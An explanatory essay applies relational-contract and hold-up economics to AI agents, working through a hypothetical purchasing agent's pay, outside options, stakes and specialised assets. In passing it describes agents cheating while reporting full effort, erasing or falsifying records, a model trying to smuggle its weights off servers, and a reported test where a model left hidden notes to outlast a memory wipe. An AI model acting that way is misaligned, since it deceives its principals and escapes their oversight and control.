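# Keeping an AI agent's exit costly through relationship-specific assets and non-portable resources

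## Leaving a relationship, and what an AI agent can take with it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out the steps needed to follow a general instruction, including steps that spend money or commit someone to a deal. Its principal is the person or organisation it works for or trades with. A principal who relies on an agent for months needs some reason to expect that it will keep doing the work, and do it honestly. Good pay can provide that reason, and so can an arrangement that leaves the agent with little if it goes, because its computing power, passwords and earnings lose their value outside the relationship. Economists have long studied such arrangements among firms, suppliers and employees, but their use on AI agents is new.

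A hypothetical manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent runs on servers that the manufacturer rents from a cloud company, and it logs in to suppliers' ordering systems with the manufacturer's passwords and digital keys. Each time the agent saves money, the manufacturer adds credits to a balance that the agent can spend on extra computing time or on projects of its own choosing. After a year, a competing manufacturer offers the agent the same work at a higher rate.

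Suppose an AI agent working for a manufacturer gets 10 units a month, counted in whatever its behaviour responds to, and a competitor advertises 12. If the agent accepts, it exits, meaning that it ends the relationship with or without the consent of its principal, the manufacturer. A party's outside option is what it can expect to get if the relationship ends. The agent's outside option may be well below 12, because it would arrive without its year of notes on which suppliers deliver late. It would therefore save the competitor less and might earn only 6. The manufacturer's outside option is a replacement agent that would need time to learn the same suppliers.

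A participation constraint is the condition that a party expects to get at least as much from staying in a relationship as from leaving it. If the agent expects a payoff of 10 from staying and 6 from leaving, the constraint holds and it stays. It would leave if it expected 12 from leaving.

An agent can stay in the relationship and still cheat. The incentive constraint is the condition that keeping to the agreement leaves a party at least as well off as breaking it. Suppose a supplier offers the agent a one-off gain worth 50 in return for a padded order, and the manufacturer would find out a month later and drop the agent. If the agent and the manufacturer dealt only once, the agent would lose nothing by taking the 50. Because they deal every month, it would lose the later months of the job.

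The discount factor determines how much those months count. It is a number between 0 and 1 by which a party multiplies a gain that comes one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of one unit next month is worth 0.9 today, and the same gain a month later is worth 0.81. A gain of one unit every month forever, starting next month, is worth 9 today. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end before the next gain. That chance can be large for an agent, since its operator may replace the model or close the project.

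The purchasing agent earns 10 units a month in the relationship and could earn 6 outside it, so honesty is worth 4 a month. At a discount factor of 0.9, that stream is worth 36, less than the bribe of 50, so the incentive constraint fails even though the participation constraint holds. The manufacturer could raise the agent's pay to 14, which widens the gap to 8 and makes the stream worth 72, more than the bribe. It could get the same result by leaving the pay at 10 and ensuring that the agent would earn only 2 elsewhere. Or it could leave pay and prospects unchanged and make the agent forfeit a saved balance of 20 on the day it is caught, which raises the loss from cheating to 56. Game theorists write this as a general inequality.

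Higher pay and worse alternatives therefore work equally well against this particular temptation. The rise in pay costs the manufacturer 4 units a month, while worse alternatives may cost it almost nothing. But worse alternatives leave the agent with less to fall back on if the manufacturer later cuts its pay, a danger economists call hold-up.

An agreement is self-enforcing when each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The manufacturer, too, must do better by honouring the credits than by wiping them. Human firms constantly rely on such agreements. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, describes relational contracts, which are informal understandings that no court will enforce and that the parties keep because they value the future relationship. These contracts usually depend on money, because payments can shift value from one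 side to the other as circumstances change. Developers typically train AI agents towards narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and the chapter leaves open what form of money or record-keeping could serve the same purpose for them. The purchasing case assumes that credits can.

Saying that the agent wants the credits, or gains from them, describes its behaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* defines an AI as "wanting" something if getting it would meaningfully change what the AI does. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, told the magazine that inner experience doesn't matter as long as the system responds to the incentive. The reasoning about exit likewise requires only that agents respond to incentives, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

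It is less clear who the party to the agreement is. Many copies of one model can run at once, and as Transformer points out, a deal with one may not bind the others. In the purchasing case, the natural candidate is the running system with its own memory and accounts. When that system leaves, the other copies of the model stay.

### Three kinds of exit

An agent that accepts the competitor's offer moves to another principal. An agent can also end the relationship by ceasing to perform, or, in principle, by leaving to operate without anyone's permission. These kinds of exit require different resources, so a measure that makes one difficult may leave another almost effortless.

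An agent that moves to another principal can expect the new one to supply servers and logins. The assets that matter are those that make it worth more there than a fresh copy of the same model: its memory of suppliers and prices, any savings it can transfer, and a track record that others can check. The track record may be harder to move than it looks. The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare plans to let agents identify themselves to merchants under names such as research.example.cloudflare.pay. Papper explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that the agent's identity is a delegate of the customer's account. A reputation earned under such a name would presumably stay with the customer.

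An agent can stop performing without taking anything with it. The purchasing agent might refuse to place orders, or place them carelessly while reporting full effort. If it stays in the relationship, a non-portable resource, which it can use there but cannot take away, gives the manufacturer leverage only if the manufacturer notices the poor performance and cuts off access. Detection therefore matters more here than confinement. Hadfield and Koh note that records sustain cooperation because others can see and punish bad behaviour, and they warn that without robust infrastructure agents might erase or falsify those records.

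Transformer offers a hypothetical example of operation without permission, in which developers catch an unreleased model trying to smuggle a copy of itself off the company's servers. The copy would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a machine to run on, and either stolen access or funds that any seller accepts to keep the machine running. A good reputation among purchasing departments would help it little, and credits that only the manufacturer honours would not help at all.

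Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that closing an agent's lawful exits makes the unlawful one more attractive. He told the publication Transformer, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." The argument is strongest when the agent also gets nothing from staying. If the manufacturer shuts out the competitor, the purchasing agent still has its present job, but that job is then its only cooperative option, and the manufacturer sets the terms.

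### What agents hold in late 2026, and who owns it

Several companies now sell wallets or accounts for agents, but the agent owns less than those names suggest. In the most cautious designs, it holds nothing between purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar product from the payments company Stripe. The agent requests a one-time card or a payment token, which can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant, and the user reviews each request before the agent receives the card or token. Stripe plans to let users waive some of those reviews. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) predicts that approval of each purchase will generally disappear,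 arguing that an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button.

Other designs give the agent a standing balance. In Cloudflare's, a human customer owns an Account Wallet, and agents operate separate Virtual Wallets up to a cap the customer sets. The customer adds and removes the funds. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the money would arrive by bank transfer and be converted into stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. At the announcement, customers could only reserve a name. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase offers agents a standalone wallet to hold and spend stablecoins, but the agent never has access to the private keys, the secret codes that control the funds. Circle, which issues its own stablecoin, likewise leaves custody with the user. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments firm Ant International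 that an agent can "hold", though the business can step in. Ant covers the whole loss if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction, so the agent has nothing of its own at stake.

An agent comes closest to possessing assets when it holds a key to them. On the TON blockchain, an agent with an active operator key fully controls the balance in its own wallet, though the user can withdraw the funds, change the key or deactivate the agent at any time. If the agent moved the money first, the user could no longer withdraw it, which is presumably one reason the documentation advises users to limit how much they put in.

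The wallet company Cobo (2026) splits control further by requiring two key shares for everyday payments, one on the agent's machine and one at Cobo. The agent's access key lapses as soon as the user ends the task's authorisation. Cobo's terms describe the agent as the wallet's owner only before a human has linked the wallet to an app. Until then, the agent has no spending restrictions, but the terms limit the wallet to testing and forbid its use with real assets. Linking permanently transfers ownership to the user.

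Under the same terms, an agent cannot open an account or make a contract in its own name, and it "possesses no rights independent of the authorisation" that the user grants. Everything it does counts as the user's act. These are one company's terms, but they fit the general law in the United States, where AI systems are not legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states that have banned AI personhood outright: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy dates Tennessee's act to April 2026 and summarises it as excluding artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also expressly bar AI systems from owning property. AI Frontiers expects the bans to have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no such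 rights to lose; they mainly stop judges from recognising those rights later. The bans do not settle whether agents may run a corporation, which can own property, and that may prove to be the way around them.

The purchasing agent's credits legally belong to the manufacturer. The agent cannot sue if the manufacturer wipes the balance, and a court cannot make the agent pay for a padded order. Hadfield and Koh observe that legal personhood for agents would require assets in the agent's own name, under its control and open to seizure, along with a system of identity and registration that does not yet exist. Wagman lists those who might bear the loss when an agent stays within its budget but misjudges what its user wanted: the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the platform and the payment company. The list does not include the agent, and no rule yet determines which of the five is liable.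 The law can put pressure on the people around an agent, but anything the agent itself stands to lose has to come from the relationship.

Rented compute follows the same pattern, though agents have somewhat more freedom in practice. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy additional inference, the computing that runs a model, within limits the user sets. Doolpa's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Open Accounts, Buy Domains* (2026), a secondary account of a joint launch in April, reports that agents already open Cloudflare accounts and start paid subscriptions without a human visiting the site, under a default cap of $100 a month per provider. An agent with that power can get a place to run software, but it cannot keep it after the person behind the payment method stops paying, unless it has found other funds.

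Memory is the most important thing an agent could take to another principal. An agent's memory store is a set of files or a database that it writes to and consults later, on machines that belong to someone else. The agent cannot own property, so the store belongs to the user or to one of the companies that supply the service, depending on their contracts. Agents have sometimes acted to preserve such information anyway. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating that its memory would be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. The purchasing agent's notes on late suppliers are the only thing the competing manufacturer cannot get elsewhere. If the agent runs on a commercially available model, the manufacturer can rent the rest without making the agent an offer.

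## When cooperation enforces itself, with the cost of leaving included

No court will enforce the purchasing agent's bargain with the manufacturer, so the bargain has to be self-enforcing, and a few lines of algebra show when it is. The standard treatment is *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989). It grew partly out of Bentley MacLeod's question about how firms run by their own workers survived when any member could leave. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) recall, in a retrospective with the same title, that successful cooperatives typically have some form of exit cost. MacLeod then showed, in a model of repeated dealings, that cooperation requires such a cost.

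### The agent's side

Let *w* be the agent's monthly pay and *c* its monthly cost of doing the work, including computing time it could have used for something else. Its outside option, *u*, is its net monthly income after leaving. An honest agent gets *w* − *c* every month. An agent that cheats gets *w* − *c* this month plus a one-time gain, *g*, made up of the bribe and any effort saved. From next month it gets only *u*. It also forfeits its stake, *F*, which is whatever disappears at once when it leaves or the manufacturer catches it, such as a saved balance.

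This month's *w* − *c* is the same in both cases and drops out. That leaves *g* today to set against a loss of *w* − *c* − *u* in every month from the next one on. At a discount factor of δ, one unit a month forever, starting next month, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ). The agent therefore does at least as well by staying honest when

δ/(1−δ) · (*w* − *c* − *u*) + *F* ≥ *g*

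Pay and the outside option matter only through the difference between them, which is why higher pay and worse alternatives were interchangeable in the earlier example. The multiplier doesn't apply to the stake because the agent loses the stake all at once, and the amount lost doesn't depend on how long the relationship would have lasted.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, derived a closely related condition for factory and office workers. They asked how high a wage must be to stop a worker from shirking. That wage rises with the worker's prospects after dismissal and with the chance that the job will end anyway, and it falls as the firm gets better at catching shirkers. If a dismissed worker could immediately get an equally good job, no wage would be high enough. In their model, the cost of leaving comes from unemployment, without any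 single employer having to arrange it.

### The manufacturer's side, and the two together

The manufacturer has promises to keep as well. Suppose the agent's work is worth *y* a month to it, and that with a replacement it would clear π a month. It can make a one-time gain of *b* by breaking its word, for example by selling a copy of the agent's supplier notes that it had promised to keep private. If it does, the agent leaves or stops cooperating. By the same reasoning as before, the manufacturer keeps its word when

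δ/(1−δ) · (*y* − *w* − π) ≥ *b*

Adding the two conditions removes the pay, since every unit the agent receives is a unit the manufacturer gives up:

δ/(1−δ) · (*y* − *c* − *u* − π) + *F* ≥ *g* + *b*

The expression in brackets is the relational surplus, the two parties' combined gain from continuing rather than separating. The joint condition requires that the future value of this surplus, plus the stake, cover both parties' temptations.

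The two conditions combine into one because pay can be adjusted. The agent's condition sets a minimum for pay of *c* + *u* + (*g* − *F*)·(1−δ)/δ, and the manufacturer's sets a maximum of *y* − π − *b*·(1−δ)/δ. The joint condition holds exactly when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Some level of pay will keep both sides honest if and only if the joint condition holds, though the pay actually on offer may be too low or too high.

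MacLeod and Malcomson proved a result of this kind for an employer and a worker whose performance no court can verify. They treated the agreement as a repeated game and called it self-enforcing when, at every point, each side's plan is its best reply to the other's. They found that a self-enforcing contract requires a large enough surplus, and that with such a surplus, any division between the two can be supported by some self-enforcing contract. The 2023 retrospective restates the point in terms of losses from a breach. Only the sum of the two parties' losses matters, because a manufacturer with a lot to lose can credibly promise a reward that motivates the agent.

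*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) extended the analysis to relational contracts in which luck affects the results or only the agent knows how costly the work is. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the best such contract in Levin's model can be found among those that repeat the same terms every period, and the discounted future surplus caps any discretionary bonus. A manufacturer that owed the agent a bonus larger than the relationship was worth would do better to keep the money and let the agent go.

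The joint condition for the purchasing agent follows the same logic but has one more term. In the basic models of this literature, the principal can cheat only by withholding a bonus. A bonus increases the agent's reason to be honest and the principal's temptation to cheat by the same amount, so it cancels when the two conditions are added, leaving only the agent's temptation on the right-hand side. But the promise not to sell the agent's notes gives the agent no particular reason to refuse a bribe, so the gain from selling them, *b*, stays in the sum.

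Levin's limit also affects how a principal should use the bonus it can credibly promise. Levin shows that when results depend partly on luck, the best contract has just two levels of pay. MacLeod and Malcomson give the intuition that a party with a limited reward should attach all of it to the results most likely to come from good work. For the purchasing agent, that would mean a full bonus in months when its savings pass a threshold and none in other months, rather than a small payment for each unit saved.

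### A case in which no rate of pay is enough

The following invented numbers replace the earlier ones for the purchasing agent so that the manufacturer's side can be included. The discount factor is 0.9, so one unit a month is worth 9 today. The agent's work is worth 16 a month to the manufacturer, which pays 10 for it, and the work costs the agent 4. Each could get 4 a month elsewhere. The agent could gain 30 from a bribe, and the manufacturer could gain 10 by selling the notes. There is no stake yet.

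The manufacturer and the agent both want the relationship to continue, since each nets 6 a month inside it and 4 outside. The manufacturer will also keep its word, because breaking it would gain 10 but lose 2 a month, worth 18 today. The agent would also lose 18, but it breaks its word because it is offered a bribe of 30.

Raising the agent's pay can't solve the problem, because no rate works for both sides. The agent will turn down the bribe only if it is paid at least 11.33 a month, but once pay rises above 10.89, the manufacturer has so little left to lose that it sells the notes. The joint condition also fails, since a surplus of 4 a month is worth 36, less than the 40 that the two temptations add up to.

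Suppose the agent's outside option falls from 4 to about 2.67, perhaps because its notes are in a format that no competitor can read. If it cheated, it would then lose 3.33 a month, worth 30, which just matches the bribe. The joint condition holds, at 48 against 40, and the existing pay of 10 satisfies both parties. The manufacturer gets no more from the work than before, so the relational surplus has grown only because the agent's outside option is worse.

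A smaller fall in the agent's outside option would have been enough if the manufacturer had also paid more. With an outside option of 3.56 and pay of 10.89, both conditions hold exactly. Pay and confinement are partial substitutes even where pay alone fails, and a principal that relies on confinement alone has to reduce the agent's outside option by about three times as much.

A stake can have the same effect without changing those prospects. Suppose a third party holds 12 units of the agent's earnings and will destroy them if the agent cheats. The agent would then lose 12 at once and 18 in future income, a total of 30. The manufacturer's temptation is unchanged, and the joint condition again compares 48 with 40.

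The third party has to destroy the stake even if both sides object, though. Once the agent has cheated, it and the manufacturer would both rather share the 12 units than lose them. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) explains that a standard model doesn't let the parties commit to throwing money away because they would have a joint incentive to release themselves from the obligation. If the third party let them split the stake evenly, the agent would lose only 6 units of it by cheating, and its total loss of 24 would no longer outweigh the bribe.

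The two outside options enter the joint condition in the same way, so the agent need not be the one confined. In the original case, the manufacturer's fallback might drop to 2.67 instead, perhaps because it has closed its old purchasing department. If it also raises the agent's pay to 11.33, the agent would lose 30 by cheating and the manufacturer would lose 18, enough to keep both honest. This arrangement supports cooperation just as well, though the manufacturer has less reason to like it.

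The principal's alternatives matter too. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that a firm's informal promises can become unworkable if the firm would do too well after breaking them. Many principals of AI agents may be in this position, because they can rent a fresh copy of the same model within minutes. If the manufacturer could clear 6 a month with a replacement, it would lose nothing by breaking its word at the current pay. Even with the agent's outside option down at 2.67, the surplus would be worth only 30, which is less than the temptations of 40, so cooperation would not enforce itself.

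### A stake that the manufacturer can seize

The 12 units were effective because the manufacturer couldn't access them. Suppose the manufacturer holds the balance itself, as the users of most agent wallets in effect do.

The agent's side of the calculation looks as good as before, with 30 to lose against a bribe of 30. But the manufacturer can now gain 22 by breaking its word, 10 from the notes and 12 from the balance, and would lose only 18 in future profits. The stake has added 12 to each side of the joint condition. Together the two parties now have 48 to lose and 52 to gain, so the shortfall is still 4, as it was without the stake. An agent that can work this out will expect to lose the balance whatever it does, so the prospect of losing it gives the agent no reason to refuse the bribe.

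Changing the pay doesn't help. The seizable stake lowers the minimum pay that keeps the agent honest from 11.33 to 10, but it lowers the maximum pay at which the manufacturer keeps its word by the same amount, from 10.89 to 9.56, so the minimum still exceeds the maximum.

The abstract of *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* describes the "bonding argument" as what most economists regarded as the main theoretical criticism of models in which firms pay extra to prevent shirking. According to this argument, if workers handed over a bond when they took a job, firms could discipline them by threatening to keep it and wouldn't need to pay above the market rate. In the paper, MacLeod and Malcomson reply that the bond raises the firm's gain from dismissing a good worker by exactly as much as it raises the worker's loss from dismissal. Court enforcement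 of the bond doesn't solve this problem in their model, because the court can see that the job has ended but not whose fault it was. A firm can, for example, make a worker's life so unpleasant that the worker quits.

A seizable bond is useful only for letting the firm keep more of a surplus that is already large enough to sustain cooperation. When the purchasing agent's outside option is 2.67, pay anywhere between 10 and 10.89 keeps both sides honest. If the manufacturer also holds a seizable stake of 12, the workable range becomes 8.67 to 9.56, which is just as wide but lower, and the manufacturer gains the difference. According to the 2023 retrospective, severance pay likewise shifts gains from one party to the other without changing what they can sustain.

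Explicit upfront bonds are rare in labour markets, which MacLeod and Malcomson counted in favour of their theory. This is weak support, since many workers couldn't afford to post one. The cancellation holds regardless of that evidence, because one party's loss is the other's gain. A remedy therefore has to break that link, either by keeping the stake out of the principal's reach or by making it worthless to the principal.

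### When the manufacturer answers with a pay cut

A worse outside option also lowers the pay the agent needs to stay at all, which the joint condition doesn't show. In the earlier case, the agent's outside option has fallen to 2.67 and pay of 10 keeps it honest. The agent used to need 8 a month to stay, 4 to cover its costs and 4 to match what it could get elsewhere. Now it needs only 6.67, so a manufacturer might decide that it is overpaying and cut the monthly rate by 1.33, the full amount of the fall.

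At 8.67 a month, the agent earns 4.67 after costs, compared with 2.67 outside. The gap is 2, as it was at the beginning, so the agent's loss from cheating is back to 18 and it takes the bribe of 30. The joint condition still holds, at 48 against 40, and cooperation is possible at pay between 10 and 10.89, but the manufacturer is paying less than that. All the benefit of costly exit has gone to the manufacturer, whose stake in the relationship has risen from 18 to 30, though it was already keeping its word at 18.

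So when pay is a flat monthly rate, costly exit supports cooperation only if the agent keeps part of the gain. Here the agent has to keep 1.33 a month to close the original gap between 18 and 30. If its outside option fell further, to 2, the manufacturer could safely cut pay to 9.33, but no lower.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a sensible manufacturer would not make the deeper cut. Firms there pay exactly the wage that prevents shirking, because workers would shirk at any lower wage. But those firms know how tempting it is to shirk. The manufacturer has to guess what bribes its agent will be offered, while the saving from a pay cut shows up in the next month's accounts. Paying the bare minimum also leaves no margin, so at pay of 10, a bribe of 31 is enough to turn the agent.

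The pay-cut result has an important exception. Malcomson (2010), in a survey that shares Levin's title, *Relational Incentive Contracts*, stresses that at least one party must gain from continuing, but it can be either one. The manufacturer can take more of the surplus if it pays part of the wage as a bonus after checking the month's orders. Suppose total pay is 9.11 and the manufacturer holds back 8 until the check. An agent that cheats loses the 8 and future income worth 22, which together match the bribe. The manufacturer could gain 18 by keeping the bonus and selling the notes, but it would lose 26, so its promise to pay the bonus is credible. The agent therefore stays honest for less than the 10 it would need at a flat rate.

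Pushing this further gets awkward. With total pay of 8.67 a month, the bonus would have to be at least 12, so the agent would have to hand over 3.33 at the start of each month and get it back as part of the bonus at the end. MacLeod and Malcomson show that, in principle, a worker can receive none of the surplus and still perform. The incentive then comes entirely from money the employer has yet to pay, and the worker has to believe the employer will pay it. An AI agent with no standing in court would be relying heavily on the manufacturer's continuing interest in its own profits.

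### What the conditions take for granted

The calculations assume that each side notices when the other cheats. Malcomson allows for imperfect checking by dividing the agent's temptation by the probability of detection. If the manufacturer spots only half of all padded orders, a bribe of 30 has the effect of a bribe of 60. At pay of 10, the agent would then take the bribe even if it had nothing outside the relationship, because its future income would be worth only 54. Removing its outside options would be enough only if pay also rose to at least 10.67. Better auditing would achieve the same result while harming the agent far less. A manufacturer that can't tell padded orders from honest ones gains little from confining the agent, however severely.

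The conditions also assume that nobody knows when the last month will be. If both parties knew the project would close in December, the manufacturer would have no future profits to protect that month and would break its word. An agent that foresaw this would have no reason to stay honest in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. MacLeod and Malcomson avoid the problem by assuming that both sides live forever, though they concede in their retrospective that people do cooperate in experiments with a known end. An uncertain end is much less damaging. A one-in-ten chance each month that the project will close is consistent with everything above and would by itself produce the discount factor of 0.9.

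The results are sensitive to that number. If the monthly chance of closure were one in five, a unit a month would be worth 4 today instead of 9. The surplus of 5.33 that costly exit made possible would then be worth about 21, roughly half of what the joint condition requires. A discount factor of 0.91 would have made cooperation self-enforcing in the original case, without making anyone's prospects worse, if the manufacturer had raised pay to about 11. A principal that can credibly promise a longer relationship may not need to make leaving costly.

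A stake is less exposed to this problem, because its value doesn't depend on future months. If a third party held a stake of 30 units, the agent would have no reason to take the bribe even if everyone knew which month was the last, though the manufacturer would still sell the notes.

The agent that cheats must also be the one that bears the loss. A human employee fired for taking a bribe bears that loss, but an operator can reset an AI agent's memory, replace its model or start a new copy. An agent that expects to be replaced next month anyway loses nothing by cheating today. The algebra also treats *u* and *g* as fixed, though both are likely to rise as agents become more capable. It also assumes that a unit of pay is worth the same to whoever holds it. If the agent already has more credits than it can use, a raise costs the manufacturer money without making the agent more honest.

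One manufacturer also has only partial control over the outside option. *Moral Hazard and Unemployment in Competitive Equilibrium* points out that the market determines this option, though models of this kind usually treat it as given. Other firms might refuse an agent that had cheated, but Malcomson notes that relationships end for many reasons and that outsiders often can't tell a breach from an ordinary parting. A competitor that can't tell the difference will either hire the cheat or turn away honest agents as well.

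The manufacturer may be tempted to forgive an agent it catches taking a bribe, because the relationship could still produce a surplus. But if the agent expects forgiveness on the old terms, the threat of dismissal won't deter it. The 2023 retrospective describes a solution in which cooperation resumes but all the future gains go to the injured party. As restitution, for example, the agent could pay a fine worth 30 in today's terms and go back to work at 10 a month, which would leave it exactly as badly off as if it had been dismissed. The agent would need enough savings to pay the fine, and the manufacturer would have to leave those savings alone until then.

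Meeting every condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the agent believes the manufacturer will sell its notes regardless, it will take the bribe. If the manufacturer expects the agent to take the bribe, it might as well sell the notes, and both beliefs turn out to be correct. MacLeod and Malcomson found the same problem across a whole labour market, where jobs can stay empty and workers unemployed because neither side trusts the other to carry out a bargain that would benefit both. The parties therefore need some shared understanding of what they have promised and what counts as a breach. Researchers have only begun to study how AI agents reach one. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives language-model agents a bargaining task in which they write contracts, ranging from formal code to ordinary prose. It describes agents that negotiate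 and carry out their own terms as largely unexplored.

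## Specialised assets and the hold-up problem

The two outside options in the joint condition depend largely on what each party has built or learned for the relationship, and on how much of it others could use.

Economists call an asset relationship-specific if it is worth more in one relationship than in its next-best use. Williamson's Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists six forms. The table gives a business example of each and the nearest equivalent for the purchasing agent.

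| Form | Business example | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A die that stamps the doors of one car model | A script that fits only the manufacturer's ordering system |
| Human | Skill that an employee learns on one firm's machines | Notes on suppliers, or tuning on the manufacturer's past orders |
| Site | A plant next to a customer's factory | Software set up inside the manufacturer's private network |
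| Dedicated | Extra capacity for a single large customer | Computing capacity reserved for the manufacturer's orders |
| Brand name | A shop's reputation under a chain's name | A track record under an account name that the manufacturer controls |
| Temporal | Printing a newspaper that must go out tonight | Orders that must go out before a production deadline |

Some of this specificity is obvious from the start, and some builds up as people learn on the job. Williamson argues that either kind can turn a competition among many bidders into a relationship between two parties with few good alternatives. A year ago, the manufacturer could have hired any of dozens of agents. Now only one of them knows its suppliers, and that agent knows few other suppliers.

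*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) provides the classic measure of this dependence. In its example, a publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, leaving the owner $4,000, but would bring in only $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. The $3,000 difference is the press's quasi-rent. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, so the first can capture at most $2,000 of the quasi-rent by pushing down the price before the owner switches.

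The owner also has to cover $4,000 a day for the purchase of the press and just breaks even at $5,500, so any price cut means a loss over the life of the press. But the owner has already spent the purchase money, and would still rather print for $3,600 than leave. Demanding a price cut in this situation is called a hold-up.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher, for example by threatening to withdraw the press when no other is available at short notice. Even if the threat is illegal, the newspaper might miss several editions before a court acts. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who can delay printing and use a press anywhere in the country, generally did not.

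### An investment that nobody makes

Suppose the purchasing agent could build a tool that forecasts the manufacturer's orders, using 6 units of computing time it could have spent on its own projects. The tool would be worth 10 units if the agent stayed with the manufacturer and 2 if it took the tool to a competitor. The tool is worth building, since it would create 10 units of value and use 6.

Once the tool exists, the agent has already spent the 6 units, and the parties have to agree on a price. The agent can count on 2 from the competitor, but the other 8 depends on a deal with the manufacturer. If they split the 8 evenly, the agent gets 2 + 4 = 6, which only covers what it spent, so it has no reason to build the tool. If it got 40% of the 8, it would receive 5.2 and lose 0.8, so an agent that foresees this won't build the tool.

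In general, let an investment cost *k* and be worth *v* in the relationship and *a* elsewhere, and let the investor's share of the gain from agreeing be *s*. The investor goes ahead only if it at least breaks even:

*a* + *s*(*v* − *a*) ≥ *k*

Each unit cut from the asset's value elsewhere lowers the investor's reward by 1 − *s*, or half a unit under an even split. If the manufacturer made the forecasting tool useless to competitors, the agent's reward would fall from 6 to 5 and it would certainly not build the tool. If the tool were worth 4 elsewhere, the agent would get 7 and build it, and the manufacturer would get 3 instead of nothing.

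The hold-up problem qualifies the earlier result that a worse outside option supports cooperation at little cost to the manufacturer. That calculation held the value of the agent's work fixed, but the agent has less reason to build an asset that ties it down, so the value of its work may fall. Klein and colleagues expect firms that fear being "locked in" to make less specific investments, and to pay for standby equipment and larger stocks that they would not otherwise need. These precautions use up resources, so they reduce the parties' combined gains instead of only redistributing them.

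Agreeing on the price in advance can solve the hold-up problem, depending on who completes the trade. *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) studies a seller whose investment benefits only the buyer, where a court can see whether the trade took place but not whether the seller invested. In the forecasting case, the manufacturer could promise to pay 7 if it switches the tool on. It would switch on a tool worth 10 but not a worthless one, so the agent would get 7 for good work and nothing for bad. If the agent controls the switch instead, the promise fails, because the agent could install a worthless tool, switch it on and collect the 7. Its reward for a good tool is then at most its bargaining share of the value, and it won't invest if the cost is higher. Since an AI agent cannot sue for payment, an independent party, such as an escrow service, must also hold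 the money.

A principal can also deliberately make an agent's assets specific to their relationship. Klein and colleagues describe the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze, which required its franchisees to buy all the equipment for making soft ice cream except a patented feeder. They could only rent the feeder, for a dollar a month. A franchisee that lost its franchise would keep the machines but lose the part that made them valuable. Klein and colleagues believe the chain intended this loss to penalise franchisees who let quality slip. The manufacturer could do something similar by letting the agent build its own tools while lending it the login those tools need.

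The rented feeder also gave the chain power over franchisees who had done nothing wrong. A chain that abused this power would struggle to sell new franchises, but Klein and colleagues asked what would restrain one that had finished growing. They answered, in part, that cheating would reduce the brand's resale value, and they knew of no chain that had systematically cheated its franchisees like this. A manufacturer with a single purchasing agent has no future franchisees to attract, so only the value of that one relationship could restrain it.

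### Who should own the asset

Parties cannot agree on every price in advance because nobody can foresee every tool that will be worth building. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore therefore asked who should own the asset, since the owner decides what happens to it in cases the contract doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) summarise the answer in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*: joint profit is highest when the asset belongs to the party whose earlier decisions affect that profit most, counting only decisions that no contract can specify. If those decisions are mainly the agent's, the best solution may be to sell the firm to the agent.

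Blonski and Herbold (2024) give a numerical example of the hold-up problem in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*. One partner chooses how much to invest in work that involves a shared asset. Investing nothing yields an output of 14. A medium investment costs 6 and yields 22, and a high one costs 9 and yields 26. The high investment is best for the pair, leaving 17 after costs. If the investor owns the asset, either the medium or the high investment would earn 8 outside the partnership. If the partners split the gain from agreement evenly, the investor nets 7 from investing nothing, 9 from the medium investment and 8 from the high one, and so chooses medium.

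Joint ownership here means that neither partner can use the asset without the other's consent. This reduces what the investor could earn outside the partnership from 8 to 2. The medium investment then nets only 6, less than the 7 from not investing, so the investor doesn't invest. Sole ownership encourages investment because it improves the owner's outside option, whereas confinement worsens it. It still doesn't produce the high investment, because the extra effort is worth nothing to anyone else.

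Ownership can encourage wasteful investment too. Blonski and Herbold add an investment that costs 3 and raises what an owner could earn elsewhere to 12, but does nothing for the partnership. A sole owner would make it and net 10, even though the pair's total after costs drops to 11. The investor would not make it under joint ownership. An AI agent might similarly spend its computing time on a portfolio to show other principals.

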